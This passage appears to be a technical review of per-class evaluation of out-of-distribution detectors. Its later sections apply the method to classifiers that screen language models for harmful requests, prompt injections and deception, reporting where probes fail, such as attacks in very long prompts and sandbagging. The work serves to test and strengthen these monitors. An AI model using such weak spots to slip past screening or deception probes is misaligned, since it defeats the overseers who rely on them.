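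Better methods use the fact that a sorted sample locates the ends of a distribution more precisely than its middle. In a test on photographs with several labels each, the usual method gave an upper limit of 1.0 for a tail average, the highest possible value. The version that Snell and colleagues designed for tails gave 0.419, about twice the actual value of 0.207. The approach also uses one curve to give simultaneously valid limits for the mean, the quantiles and the tail average, so an auditor can choose a measure after the test.

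Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, obtain tighter limits by asking where a stated number of future losses will fall:

1. Sort the n observed losses. They divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals.
2. Consider the m future losses. Every way of distributing them among the intervals is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the losses.
3. For each arrangement, move every future loss up to the top of its interval and compute the tail average.
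4. Take the value that the results stay below in, say, 90% of the arrangements. If there are too many arrangements to list, use a random sample of them.

If 64 OOD classes and the next one were all random draws from the same catalogue, the chance that the next one would be harder to detect than all 64 is 1 in 65. The chance that at least one of the next ten would be harder than all 64 is 10 in 74, or about 14%.

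Shi and colleagues tested their method on photographs with several labels each. Using 200 observed losses, they aimed to keep the average loss in the worst fifth of cases below 0.4 with 90% confidence. Snell and colleagues' method succeeded in every run but was far too conservative, ending 0.33 from the target on average. Shi and colleagues' method succeeded in 96% of runs, ended 0.08 from the target and attached 3.3 labels to each image instead of 6.8. An alternative whose guarantee holds only for very large samples succeeded in 84% of runs, below the required 90%.

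To use these methods for OOD detection, an evaluator has to treat each class as one observation. If each image were an observation instead, the tail average would be 100% for any detector that accepts more than a tenth of the images, because the worst tenth would all be accepted images. But NINCO's classes are not a random sample, so the limits don't apply to them. The limits would apply to ImageNet-21K if the classes were drawn from it at random and the contaminated images were removed. They don't cover inputs that an adversary selects, or images from a camera that has moved to a new place. Shi and colleagues name such changes in the data as the main limitation of their method.

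### The worst version of one image

In research on adversarial attacks, "worst case" instead means the slight change to a particular OOD image's pixels that is most likely to make a detector accept it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train classifiers with a provable limit on the effect of such changes.

The method covers every version of an image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. There are too many versions to test one by one, so the method starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel could have and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could have. This gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence across all the versions. Training lowers that limit on a collection of OOD images. The guarantees also held for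 OOD data not seen in training, and classification accuracy fell only slightly.

A later method, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a certified filter that separates ID from OOD inputs. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary OOD detection. ProoD also prevents the classifier from growing more confident as inputs move further from the training data.

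A certificate of this kind applies to one image and its near copies. Proof that no small change to one donut photograph can raise its score to the threshold doesn't cover other donut photographs or any photographs of fur seals. The worst-class FPR is measured on unaltered photographs, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could raise it. An attacker who can choose the object may not need to alter any pixels, since the vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance accepts ordinary photographs of fur seals as in-distribution 98% of the time.

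An evaluator with a certified detector can report both kinds of worst case. For each OOD class, count the images whose certified upper limit reaches the threshold τ:

certified FPR of class k = (number of images in class k with upper limit ≥ τ) / n_k.

No attack within the permitted ε can push the class's FPR on those test images above this share. The highest certified FPR among the classes is therefore an upper bound for an attacker who picks the most favorable class on the list and also alters the pixels. This bound is often pessimistic, because the calculated limit on the score can be higher than any score an attacker could reach.

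## Comparing two detectors when the winner changes from class to class

A claim that one OOD detector improves on another usually rests on two means. But the better detector can change from one dataset to another, as Tajwar and colleagues found, and two detectors with nearly equal means can fail on different classes. An evaluator can judge the claim by pairing the results class by class:

1. Score the same images with both detectors, and set both thresholds on the same ID images.
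2. In each OOD class, subtract one detector's FPR from the other's.
3. Count the wins, losses and ties.
4. List the largest differences in each direction and look at which classes they come from.
5. Remove the largest wins one at a time until the lead disappears. If it disappears after one or two, the gain comes from a few classes.
6. Test whether chance could explain the remaining pattern.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance against the original

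Relative Mahalanobis distance, which also uses the distance to the training data as a whole, was designed to improve on plain Mahalanobis distance for near-OOD inputs, the kind NINCO was built to contain. On the vision transformer, however, Bitterwolf and colleagues report a class-mean FPR of 31.2% for the relative version and 27.5% for the plain one, which is 3.7 points lower.

| OOD class | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Lead of the original |
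|---|---|---|---|
| Cupcakes | 35.0% | 83.8% | 48.8 |
| *M. wesenbergii* | 3.0% | 30.3% | 27.3 |
| California slender salamander | 42.0% | 60.0% | 18.0 |
| Doors | 60.0% | 77.0% | 17.0 |
| Windsor chairs | 15.5% | 32.4% | 16.9 |
| Waffles | 59.0% | 49.2% | −9.8 |
| Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo | 79.0% | 68.0% | −11.0 |
| Two-toed amphiuma | 68.8% | 54.0% | −14.8 |

Across 62 of the 64 classes, the original has the lower FPR in 33, the relative version in 18, and they tie in 11. In the other two classes, both detectors accept fewer than one image in ten, so those classes hardly affect the mean. The average lead over the 62 classes is 3.8 points, but the median is 1 point.

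The original's overall lead is spread fairly broadly across classes. It falls to 3.0 points without cupcakes and to 2.2 without the three largest wins, and it disappears only when the twelve largest wins are left out. The original does better on doors, high heels, scissors, staplers and Windsor chairs, while the relative version does better on caracals and both species of octopus. The overall lead is therefore a poor guide for someone who expects mostly octopuses.

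Many of the wins are tiny. Both detectors judged the same images, so within a class only the images on which they disagree help show which is better. If one detector accepts k fewer images than the other, the evidence in its favor is strongest when it rejected every image on which they disagree. A split that one-sided, in either direction, would happen by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is below 5% only if k is at least 6. The detectors differ by six images or more in 22 classes, of which the original wins 17 and the relative version wins 5. Even in those classes, the published rates aren't enough to rule out chance, because they don't show how many disagreements went each way. An evaluator with the score of every image can count them.

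### Testing whether the lead could be chance

The **sign test** uses only the direction of each difference. It drops the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With 33 wins and 18 losses, the two-sided probability is

p = 2 × [C(51, 0) + C(51, 1) + … + C(51, 18)] / 2⁵¹ = 0.049,

where C(51, k) is the number of ways to choose k classes out of 51. This is just under the customary limit of 0.05, and the two omitted classes could move it to anywhere between about 0.03 and 0.10.

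The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** also uses the sizes of the differences. It ranks the 51 differences by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of each detector's wins. If neither detector were better, the two sums would tend to be equal. Here the original gets 945 of the 1,326 rank points and the relative version gets 381, which gives p = 0.008.

*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes the trade-off between the tests. The Wilcoxon test detects real differences more often, but it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their centre, which the sign test does not. On NINCO, the original's largest win is 48.8 points and its largest loss is 14.8, so symmetry is doubtful and the sign test is safer. An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results, because the two give noticeably different impressions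 of the same data.

The size of the lead needs a margin of error too. Treating the classes as a random sample, the standard error of the average difference is

SE (paired) = s_d / √K,

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences between the detectors. Here s_d is 10.1 points, so the standard error is 1.3 and the 95% interval for the lead runs from about 1.2 to 6.3 points. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and combined the standard errors of the two means would get 5.4 points, four times as much, and would see no evidence of a difference. Pairing helps because fur seals are hard for both detectors and gramophones are easy for both, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty.

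NINCO's classes are not a random sample, so these p-values and intervals apply to a hypothetical population of similar classes. For the 64 classes themselves, the only uncertainty comes from the choice of images. This gives the lead a standard error of at most about 0.7 points, so the original is better on average across these classes.

### Related classes are not independent

Both tests treat each class as independent evidence, but NINCO contains two octopus classes, two cuttlefish classes and seven food classes, and a detector may fail on similar classes for the same reason. The original wins on five of the seven foods. Averaging the foods into one result changes the count to 29 to 16 and raises the sign test's p-value from 0.049 to 0.07.

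All of a detector's FPRs also depend on the same threshold, so an error in it moves them all in the same direction. With 50,000 ID images, this changes an FPR by at most a few tenths of a point, but with 1,000 it can change an FPR near 50% by nearly 3 points. In 18 of the 51 classes without a tie, the two detectors' FPRs differ by 3 points or less, so a threshold error could turn several narrow losses into wins at once. Redrawing the ID images and recounting the wins, as for a single detector's margin of error, shows how much the count can change.

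Searching through many pairs also makes it more likely that a chance difference will look significant. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven scoring methods, which form 55 pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.0009. This pair misses that threshold on both tests. Someone who had planned only this comparison would not need the correction.

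### The Friedman test

The usual test for three or more detectors is the Friedman test. In each class, it ranks the m detectors from best to worst. It then adds up each detector's ranks over the n classes to get a total R_i and computes

S = 12 / (n m (m + 1)) × Σ (R_i − n(m + 1)/2)².

If the detectors are equally good, every total should be near n(m + 1)/2, and S roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The test needs no common scale and resists outliers, but it assumes the classes are independent. With two detectors, it reduces to the sign test.

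On the seven NINCO foods, the rank totals are 11 for ReAct with energy, 13 for Mahalanobis distance and 18 for max-logit, against an expected total of 14 each. The Friedman test finds no significant difference among the three (S = 3.7, p ≈ 0.16). But ReAct with energy beat max-logit on all seven foods (sign test p = 0.016, or 0.047 after a correction for three comparisons). An evaluator who followed the standard advice to compare pairs only after a significant Friedman test would miss this difference.

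### Why average ranks depend on the other detectors

When the Friedman test finds a difference, researchers often look for the responsible pairs by comparing average ranks. They declare detectors A and B different if

|average rank of A − average rank of B| / √(m(m + 1) / (6n))

exceeds a critical value. Benavoli and colleagues object that this test inherits the weakness of average ranks seen in the food example: adding other methods can change the verdict on A and B.

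Suppose detectors A and B each win half of 64 classes, so both have an average rank of 1.5. Now A's inventors add three weaker variants of A, which always rank just behind it. When B wins, it ranks first and A ranks second. When A wins, it ranks first and B ranks fifth, behind the variants. A's average rank is still 1.5, but B's is now 3. The formula gives 5.4, far above the critical value of 2.8 for five methods, so the difference between A and B counts as significant even though each still beats the other on half the classes.

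Including other methods in the comparison can also hide a real difference between two detectors. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two algorithms whose true performance differed by 1.5 standard deviations, along with three much better ones. With 20 datasets, the sign test detected the difference in 94% of simulations and the average-rank test in under 5%. The three better algorithms always took the top places, so they didn't change the gap in average rank between the other two, but they raised the gap needed for significance.

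The problem also appeared with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple probability-based classifier, with a more elaborate version on 54 datasets. They then added two other classifiers from a pool of five. The average-rank test gave a significant difference between the original two for seven of the ten possible pairs, but not for the other three. The Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0002 whichever pair was added.

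They recommend the sign or Wilcoxon test for each pair, corrected for the number of comparisons, and prefer Bayesian versions of these tests. However, the correction for the first two tests still depends on which other methods are compared. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) demonstrates this with two leading time-series classifiers. Its simulation adds a weakened copy of a classifier, made by mixing the classifier's accuracies with those of a poorer one. The original beats its copy on most tasks, which improves its average rank. The extra comparisons also change the corrected significance thresholds for the other pairs, so differences between the original and its rivals can gain or lose significance.

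The safest figures to publish for each pair of detectors are the wins, losses, ties, average difference and uncorrected p-value, along with the total number of comparisons. Adding another detector changes none of the existing figures except the number of comparisons, and readers can apply their own correction for multiple comparisons.

### When the network changes the winner

All the results for relative Mahalanobis distance so far come from one vision transformer. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, the order reverses, with a class-mean FPR of 42.4% for the relative version and 49.6% for the original. The relative version cuts the FPR from 92% to 63% on long-tailed silverfish and from 82% to 55% on French fries, though the original still has a much lower FPR on cupcakes. Testing the transformer alone on more images or classes would not have revealed this reversal.

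In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues measured how common such changes are by testing 21 scoring methods on 56 differently trained ResNet-50 networks. They ran every combination on eight OOD datasets, grouped into near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and synthetic. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible sources.

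| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and method | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Method alone | 7.1% |
| Pairing of method and category | 5.3% |
| Pairing of network and category | 3.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The choice of method by itself explains 7.1% of the variation, a third as much as the pairing of method and network. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD data, on which all the methods struggle, that pairing's share rose to 33.4%. The winner may still change often between OOD classes even though the pairing of method and category explains only a small share, because each category is an average over many classes and changes within it cancel out.

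SCALE, a method that reshapes the features before computing the energy, had the best average rank of the 21 methods over the 56 networks. Its average rank was only 5.15 (95% interval 4.08 to 6.22), where always winning would give 1 and ranking at random would give about 11. A Friedman test gave very strong evidence that the methods differ, with a statistic of 468. The statistic would have been 1,120 if every network had ranked the methods identically, so agreement between networks was only 42% of the maximum. The tiny p-value shows that the rankings are not random, but the method with the best average rank can still lose often.

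The objection to average ranks applies here too, because SCALE's 5.15 depends on the other 20 methods. The interval is also probably too narrow, because 15 of the 56 networks differ only in the kind and strength of their adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images) and so are not 15 independent tests.

SCALE, ReAct and some other methods did best or nearly best on the network with the original 2015-style training. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers developed these methods on such networks and tuned them to the way those networks behave. The methods can work less well on networks with newer training. One network with ordinary training had an ImageNet accuracy of 75.9% and an average AUROC of 88.9% over all methods and datasets. A network trained with a newer recipe had a higher accuracy of 80.9% but an average AUROC of only 74.3%.

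A win on one network therefore supports a claim only about that network. This is enough for a team that has already chosen its network and will not retrain it. A researcher who proposes a general method should repeat the class-by-class comparison on several networks trained differently, and report how often the winner changes. Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods based on distances or on feature statistics for heavily customised networks, and name relative Mahalanobis distance as one of the steadier ones. Their main study covers only ResNet-50, so we can't use it to predict which method will win on a transformer. De la Jara and colleagues saw the same instability in vision-language models.

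### When tuning on OOD data inflates the result

A comparison can also be unfair because one detector has already seen the kind of input on which it is tested. Many methods have constants to set, such as the level at which ReAct clips the features, and some researchers fit whole formulas to OOD images. They normally hold back some images of the same OOD dataset for testing. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested whether that is enough. They split the ID images and each OOD dataset in half, then fitted and scored each detector in two ways:

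- **Within the dataset:** fit on one half of an OOD dataset and test on the other half.
- **Held out:** fit on halves of all the other OOD datasets and test on the same images as before.

Both versions use the same ID images, and neither tests on an image used for fitting. Lee and Kang call the difference between their scores inflation, meaning the part of the gain that comes from exposure to that particular dataset. They used 11 networks with five OOD datasets, including NINCO, for ImageNet, and six network designs with six OOD datasets for CIFAR-100.

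The table shows three detectors. The first compares an image's distance to the nearest ID class with the spread of its distances to all the classes, and has nothing to tune. The second combines the same two quantities but has one adjustable constant, which Lee and Kang chose using either the dataset being tested or the other datasets. The third, a linear map, is a weighted sum of all the network's features, with weights chosen to separate ID images from OOD images.

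| AUROC | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing tuned | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Linear map | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the linear map appears to beat the untuned score by almost 14 points, but on an unfamiliar dataset it loses by 6. The gap is even clearer at a fixed threshold, where the map's FPR on ImageNet rises from 5.0% within the dataset to 35.3% when it is held out, and on CIFAR-100 from 26.2% to 79.8%.

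Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, does not explain this. Lee and Kang fitted networks of increasing size to the same 13 summary numbers per image. Increasing the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 raised the within-dataset AUROC on ImageNet from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out result fell only slightly, from 90.2% to 89.8%.

The inflation depended much more on whether the fit's inputs showed which ID class an image resembled. In one experiment, the inputs were essentially the image's distances to all the ID classes. In their normal order, these distances show that an image is close to, say, the sea lion class. A detector fitted to fur seals could then learn to flag anything near that class, which would not help it detect donuts. Sorting the distances from smallest to largest keeps the values but hides the class. On ImageNet, the average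 inflation was 8.3 points with the normal order and 3.1 with the sorted one.

Lee and Kang also derive a formula for linear maps. Let L be the distance from the centre of the ID data to the centre of the tested OOD dataset, and θ the angle between that direction and the average direction of the other OOD datasets. Then

inflation ≈ L × (1 − cos θ),

with distances in units that allow for the spread of the features, and AUROC converted to a scale without a ceiling at 100%. If all OOD datasets lay in the same direction, cos θ would be 1 and there would be no inflation. The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

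OpenOOD follows the common practice of designating one OOD dataset for choosing constants. When Lee and Kang chose their single constant on that dataset and tested on the whole benchmark, the average inflation was close to zero, at −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The designated dataset is also one of the test datasets in each benchmark, so the tuning and test data were not fully separate. The test also covered only one kind of constant, and a method with several may behave differently.

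### Splitting classes between tuning and testing

The same danger exists within a class-by-class evaluation. If a developer tunes on half of the donut photographs, the other half can no longer show how the detector handles an unfamiliar kind of object. The split should therefore follow classes instead of images:

- Put all the images of a class on one side, either tuning or testing.
- Keep related classes together, so that tuning on one octopus doesn't help with the other.
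- Keep classes from the same source together where possible. Thirty-five of NINCO's classes come from one collection, and a fitted detector could learn to recognise its style of photograph. Lee and Kang held out whole datasets, so their results don't show that a split within one dataset is safe.
- Leave the tuning classes out of the comparison for both detectors, even if only one of them was tuned.
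- Set the threshold on ID images that played no part in the tuning.

With few classes, an evaluator can divide them into groups, tune on all but one group, test on that group, and repeat this for every group. Each group's result then comes from a slightly different version of the detector, so the results describe the tuning procedure more than any single version. Tuning on many kinds of OOD data also helps. With the class distances in their normal order, inflation on ImageNet fell from 13.7 points with one other dataset to 8.3 with four, and it was still falling.

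A developer who reads that a detector fails on fur seals, changes its scoring function and checks the seals again has tuned on the seals, even without fitting anything to them. Published class results make this easy, so anyone who later claims an improvement on NINCO should name the classes that guided the change and report the result without them.

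## Applying class-by-class reporting to classifiers that screen language models

Developers of language models also have to choose between reporting one average and reporting each result separately. They use classifiers to flag requests for help with crimes, prompt injections (instructions that an outsider has planted in an email or web page), and answers in which the model deceives its user. Many of these classifiers are probes, small models that take a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. Evaluators usually test them on several datasets unlike the training data.

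The terms change meaning here because harmful inputs are the positives. A false positive is usually a harmless input that the classifier flags, and a miss is a harmful input that it lets through. A miss is therefore closer to an image detector accepting a fur seal.

false-alarm rate = harmless inputs flagged / all harmless inputs

miss rate = harmful inputs let through / all harmful inputs

Reports should give both rates by category. A single accuracy figure can hide either one, and *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that accuracy can stay high when most inputs are harmless, even if the classifier misses many harmful ones. For example, if 1% of requests are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

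Classifiers also err in opposite directions. Among the 18 that *TRACE* (2026) compares, LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma models had much higher false-alarm rates than miss rates. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that the average classifier missed more than half of the violations in social media content.

### A 0.5% false-alarm rate on a million requests

Suppose a classifier screens a million harmless requests a day and flags 0.5% of them. One category, say nurses' questions about drug doses, makes up 1% of these requests and has a false-positive rate of 10%.

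| Harmless requests | Number per day | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' questions | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The nurses send 1% of the requests and get 20% of the false alarms. Their requests are about 25 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as anyone else's. If an update doubled their false-positive rate from 10% to 20%, the average would rise only from 0.5% to 0.6%.

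The example assumes that the 0.5% is an average over traffic. An unweighted average over 20 categories would also be 0.5% if the nurses' category had a rate of 10% and the other 19 had rates of zero. The classifier would then raise 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 5,000.

A random sample of traffic gives little information about small categories. Among 10,000 requests, only about 100 would come from nurses. If the classifier flagged 10 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the flag rate would run from 5.5% to 17.4%. An evaluator who cares about a small category should collect extra examples of it.

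### Prompt classifiers tested on unfamiliar datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to train and test a probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Fomin merged two of the datasets for testing and held out each dataset in turn, much as Lee and Kang did for image detectors. The probe's AUROC was 99.6% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 91.2% when the test dataset was new. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a larger drop on a different measure, from 100% accuracy on a random split to 75.5% when most of the test attacks were of types absent from training.

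Over Fomin's 17 held-out datasets, mean accuracy was 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points. The worst result was 42.8%, on a set of harmful requests called HarmBench. Some datasets contain only harmless prompts and others only harmful ones, so this mean mixes false alarms with misses. Separating them gives a mean false-alarm rate of 6.5% on the five harmless datasets and a mean miss rate of 26.8% on the six harmful ones. These averages still cover a wide range:

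| Held-out dataset | Contents | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | General questions and instructions | False alarms | 0.4% |
| Enron | Office emails | False alarms | 17.4% |
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in software output | Misses | 1.1% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | Misses | 9.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | Misses | 57.2% |

A company that relied on the 6.5% average when planning to screen office email could get nearly three times as many false alarms as it expected. Grouping datasets by type of attack can still hide large differences. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but their miss rates differ by 48 points. Fomin found more variation within types of attack than between them.

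A small change to the probe can also shift errors from one dataset to another with little effect on the average. When Fomin read the activations at a different point in the prompt, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 65.0% on HarmBench and fell from 71.4% to 29.1% on a set of email injections. Average accuracy, weighted by dataset size, fell only from 81.8% to 78.9%.

Fomin also compared the probe, at a strict threshold, with two existing classifiers. The table shows the share of harmful inputs that each caught. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Each mean is the average of the five rates above it.

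| Type of input | LlamaGuard | PromptGuard 2 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Planted instructions | 27.4% | 37.3% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 15.2% | 100.0% | 68.7% |
| Mixed datasets | 38.8% | 54.5% | 74.9% |
| **Mean of the five** | **41.5%** | **55.4%** | **64.2%** |
| **False-alarm rate** | **3.0%** | **0.4%** | **3.7%** |

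The probe has the better mean, but it would be the wrong choice for a team concerned mainly with plain harmful requests. It misses 35% of them, while LlamaGuard, which was built to catch them, misses under 3%.

### A tie that conceals a 92% miss rate

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured false alarms on four harmless test sets and misses on five sets of attacks, then combined the nine rates into a weighted mean. Ordinary harmless traffic had a weight of 50, harmless questions about cybersecurity 2, and each set of attacks 5. With these weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier, had the lowest mean error, at 2.04%.

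They also published results with the weight on attacks cut from 5 to 1. Flash fell to eighth of 15 classifiers and a probe came first. Flash's own error rates were the same as before, but the probes' thresholds had changed along with the weights. With the lower weight, a simple attention probe tied with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Test set | Error | Attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
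| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | False alarms | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | False alarms | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Conversations about security | False alarms | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 19.5% | 16.0% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Misses | 92.2% | 13.4% |
| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 59.9% | 20.9% |
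| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 1.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks reworded by a language model | Misses | 47.6% | 33.9% |
| **Published weighted mean** | | **0.94%** | **0.94%** |

Probes take far less compute to run than a second language model, so a reader who saw only the tie would have good reason to choose the probe. That probe would miss 92% of the attacks in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on attacks because the miss rates were too high, and selected a different probe that missed 3% of those attacks.

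The published means are also hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to the nine rates gives about 2.1% for the probe and 1.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than a tie. The published calculation may have used finer groups of test data. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because Kramár and colleagues published the separate rates.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used probes to flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. A false alarm is a low-stakes conversation flagged as high-stakes. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on six other datasets, where the mean AUROC was above 91%. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations,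 while the best language model they tested caught 55%.

McKenzie and colleagues kept two of the six datasets out of development. On one, a collection of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the probes beat every alternative except the largest language model. On the other, which concerned mental health, the probes did worse than almost all the alternatives, and the researchers do not know why. A mental health service that chose a probe for its average performance would probably have chosen badly. The average is a better guide for a team that uses a probe as a low-compute first filter and sends flagged conversations to a stronger model, because it can tolerate many more false alarms.

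### Deception detectors

The spread is even wider for probes that detect deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers from one language model. The mean AUROC was 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. The best result was 98.4%, on lies the model had been told to tell. The worst was 37.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, on questions that pressured the model to misstate facts it knew.

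They then trained probes for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment and exaggeration. The single probe with the best average on a validation set reached a mean AUROC of 72.1% over the ten datasets. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 79.7%, but this figure is optimistic because they picked the probes after seeing the results. When they split a dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

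The standard probe's mean of 68.9% would mislead a team worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. That probe scored 51.8% on the sandbagging dataset, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on concealment scored 65.7%. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also reports its weakest result on sandbagging, at 60.6%, compared with 87.4% and 70.6% on two insider trading tests.

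Detection results also depend on whether a model was prompted or trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on models they had prompted to lie and on 13 they had trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Guessing scores 50%. For the three detectors that use a model's activations or output probabilities, the median fell from 81–85% on prompted lies to 50–65% on trained ones. An average over tests made up mostly of prompted lies would hide this drop.

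Cooney and colleagues also describe a labelling problem similar to contamination in image datasets. A model trained to make a false statement may have come to believe it, in which case the statement is not a lie and a good detector should not flag it. They therefore used models whose written reasoning showed that they knew the truth. They also found an error in the code that set the threshold for a previously published probe. The probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it caught 73.2% after they corrected the code.

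### Consistency within a category

An average over single attempts can also hide unreliable performance on very similar inputs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam*, though for language models rather than the classifiers that screen them. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four closely related versions. They ran each question six times on each of 18 models.

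The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right four times in a row on all four versions of a question. Kelly and colleagues estimate this by calculating the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct, then multiplying the results for the four versions. If five of the six runs are correct, that chance is one in three, so occasional errors lower the score sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency.

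Consistency also varied by subject. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 69.9% on vision. These figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development.

An evaluator can apply this method to a screening classifier by writing several versions of each harmful request. The evaluator can then report the share of versions the classifier caught and the share of requests for which it caught every version.

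### Where the comparison with image classes breaks down

NINCO puts each photograph in one class, but categories of harmful text overlap. An email containing a planted instruction to do something harmful can belong to two categories. If the classifier misses that email, adding up the misses from both categories counts it twice. An evaluator can give each input all the labels that apply, report a rate for each label, and count each input only once in the totals.

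Categories that look separate may also measure much the same thing, as related image classes can. In the study by Natarajan and colleagues, probes for six kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave strongly correlated scores.

A more serious difference is that people who want harmful help may choose requests that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. Weights estimated from past traffic can then quickly become wrong, and performance on the worst category matters more than it does for most image detectors.

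An average miss rate also understates the risk from someone who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Fomin warns that good results on held-out datasets do not show that a classifier can withstand people who adapt to it, so evaluators need separate adversarial tests.

### Whether to publish the weak categories

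A public table of miss rates could show attackers where to focus. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that detailed methods for detecting deception could help someone train models that are harder to catch. The case for limited disclosure is strongest when a classifier is already in use, the weak category is dangerous and no fix is ready.

Fomin replies that attackers already get past classifiers and that defenders gain far more from learning where theirs fail. Secrecy also prevents customers and outside researchers from checking a provider's claims. A customer who sees only a good average may use the classifier for a category in which it fails.

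Fomin's argument is more convincing for research prototypes than for deployed systems. Fomin tested on public data and released the code but not the trained probes, so the results do not expose a particular company's defences. A class-by-class table for a named product would give attackers more specific help, and Fomin does not measure how much.

A provider should normally publish the false-alarm rate for every category, because these rates give attackers little help and matter to the people wrongly flagged. The provider can give the full table of miss rates to auditors and to customers who agree to keep it confidential. The public version can state how many categories were tested, how many exceeded a fixed limit and the highest miss rate, without naming the worst category until the provider has corrected the problem.

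Providers can also publish some test items and keep the rest private. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the others so that developers could not train models on them. For a screening classifier, a private set would also keep attackers from studying the exact test inputs. Outsiders would still have to take the provider's word for the results unless an independent body ran the private test.
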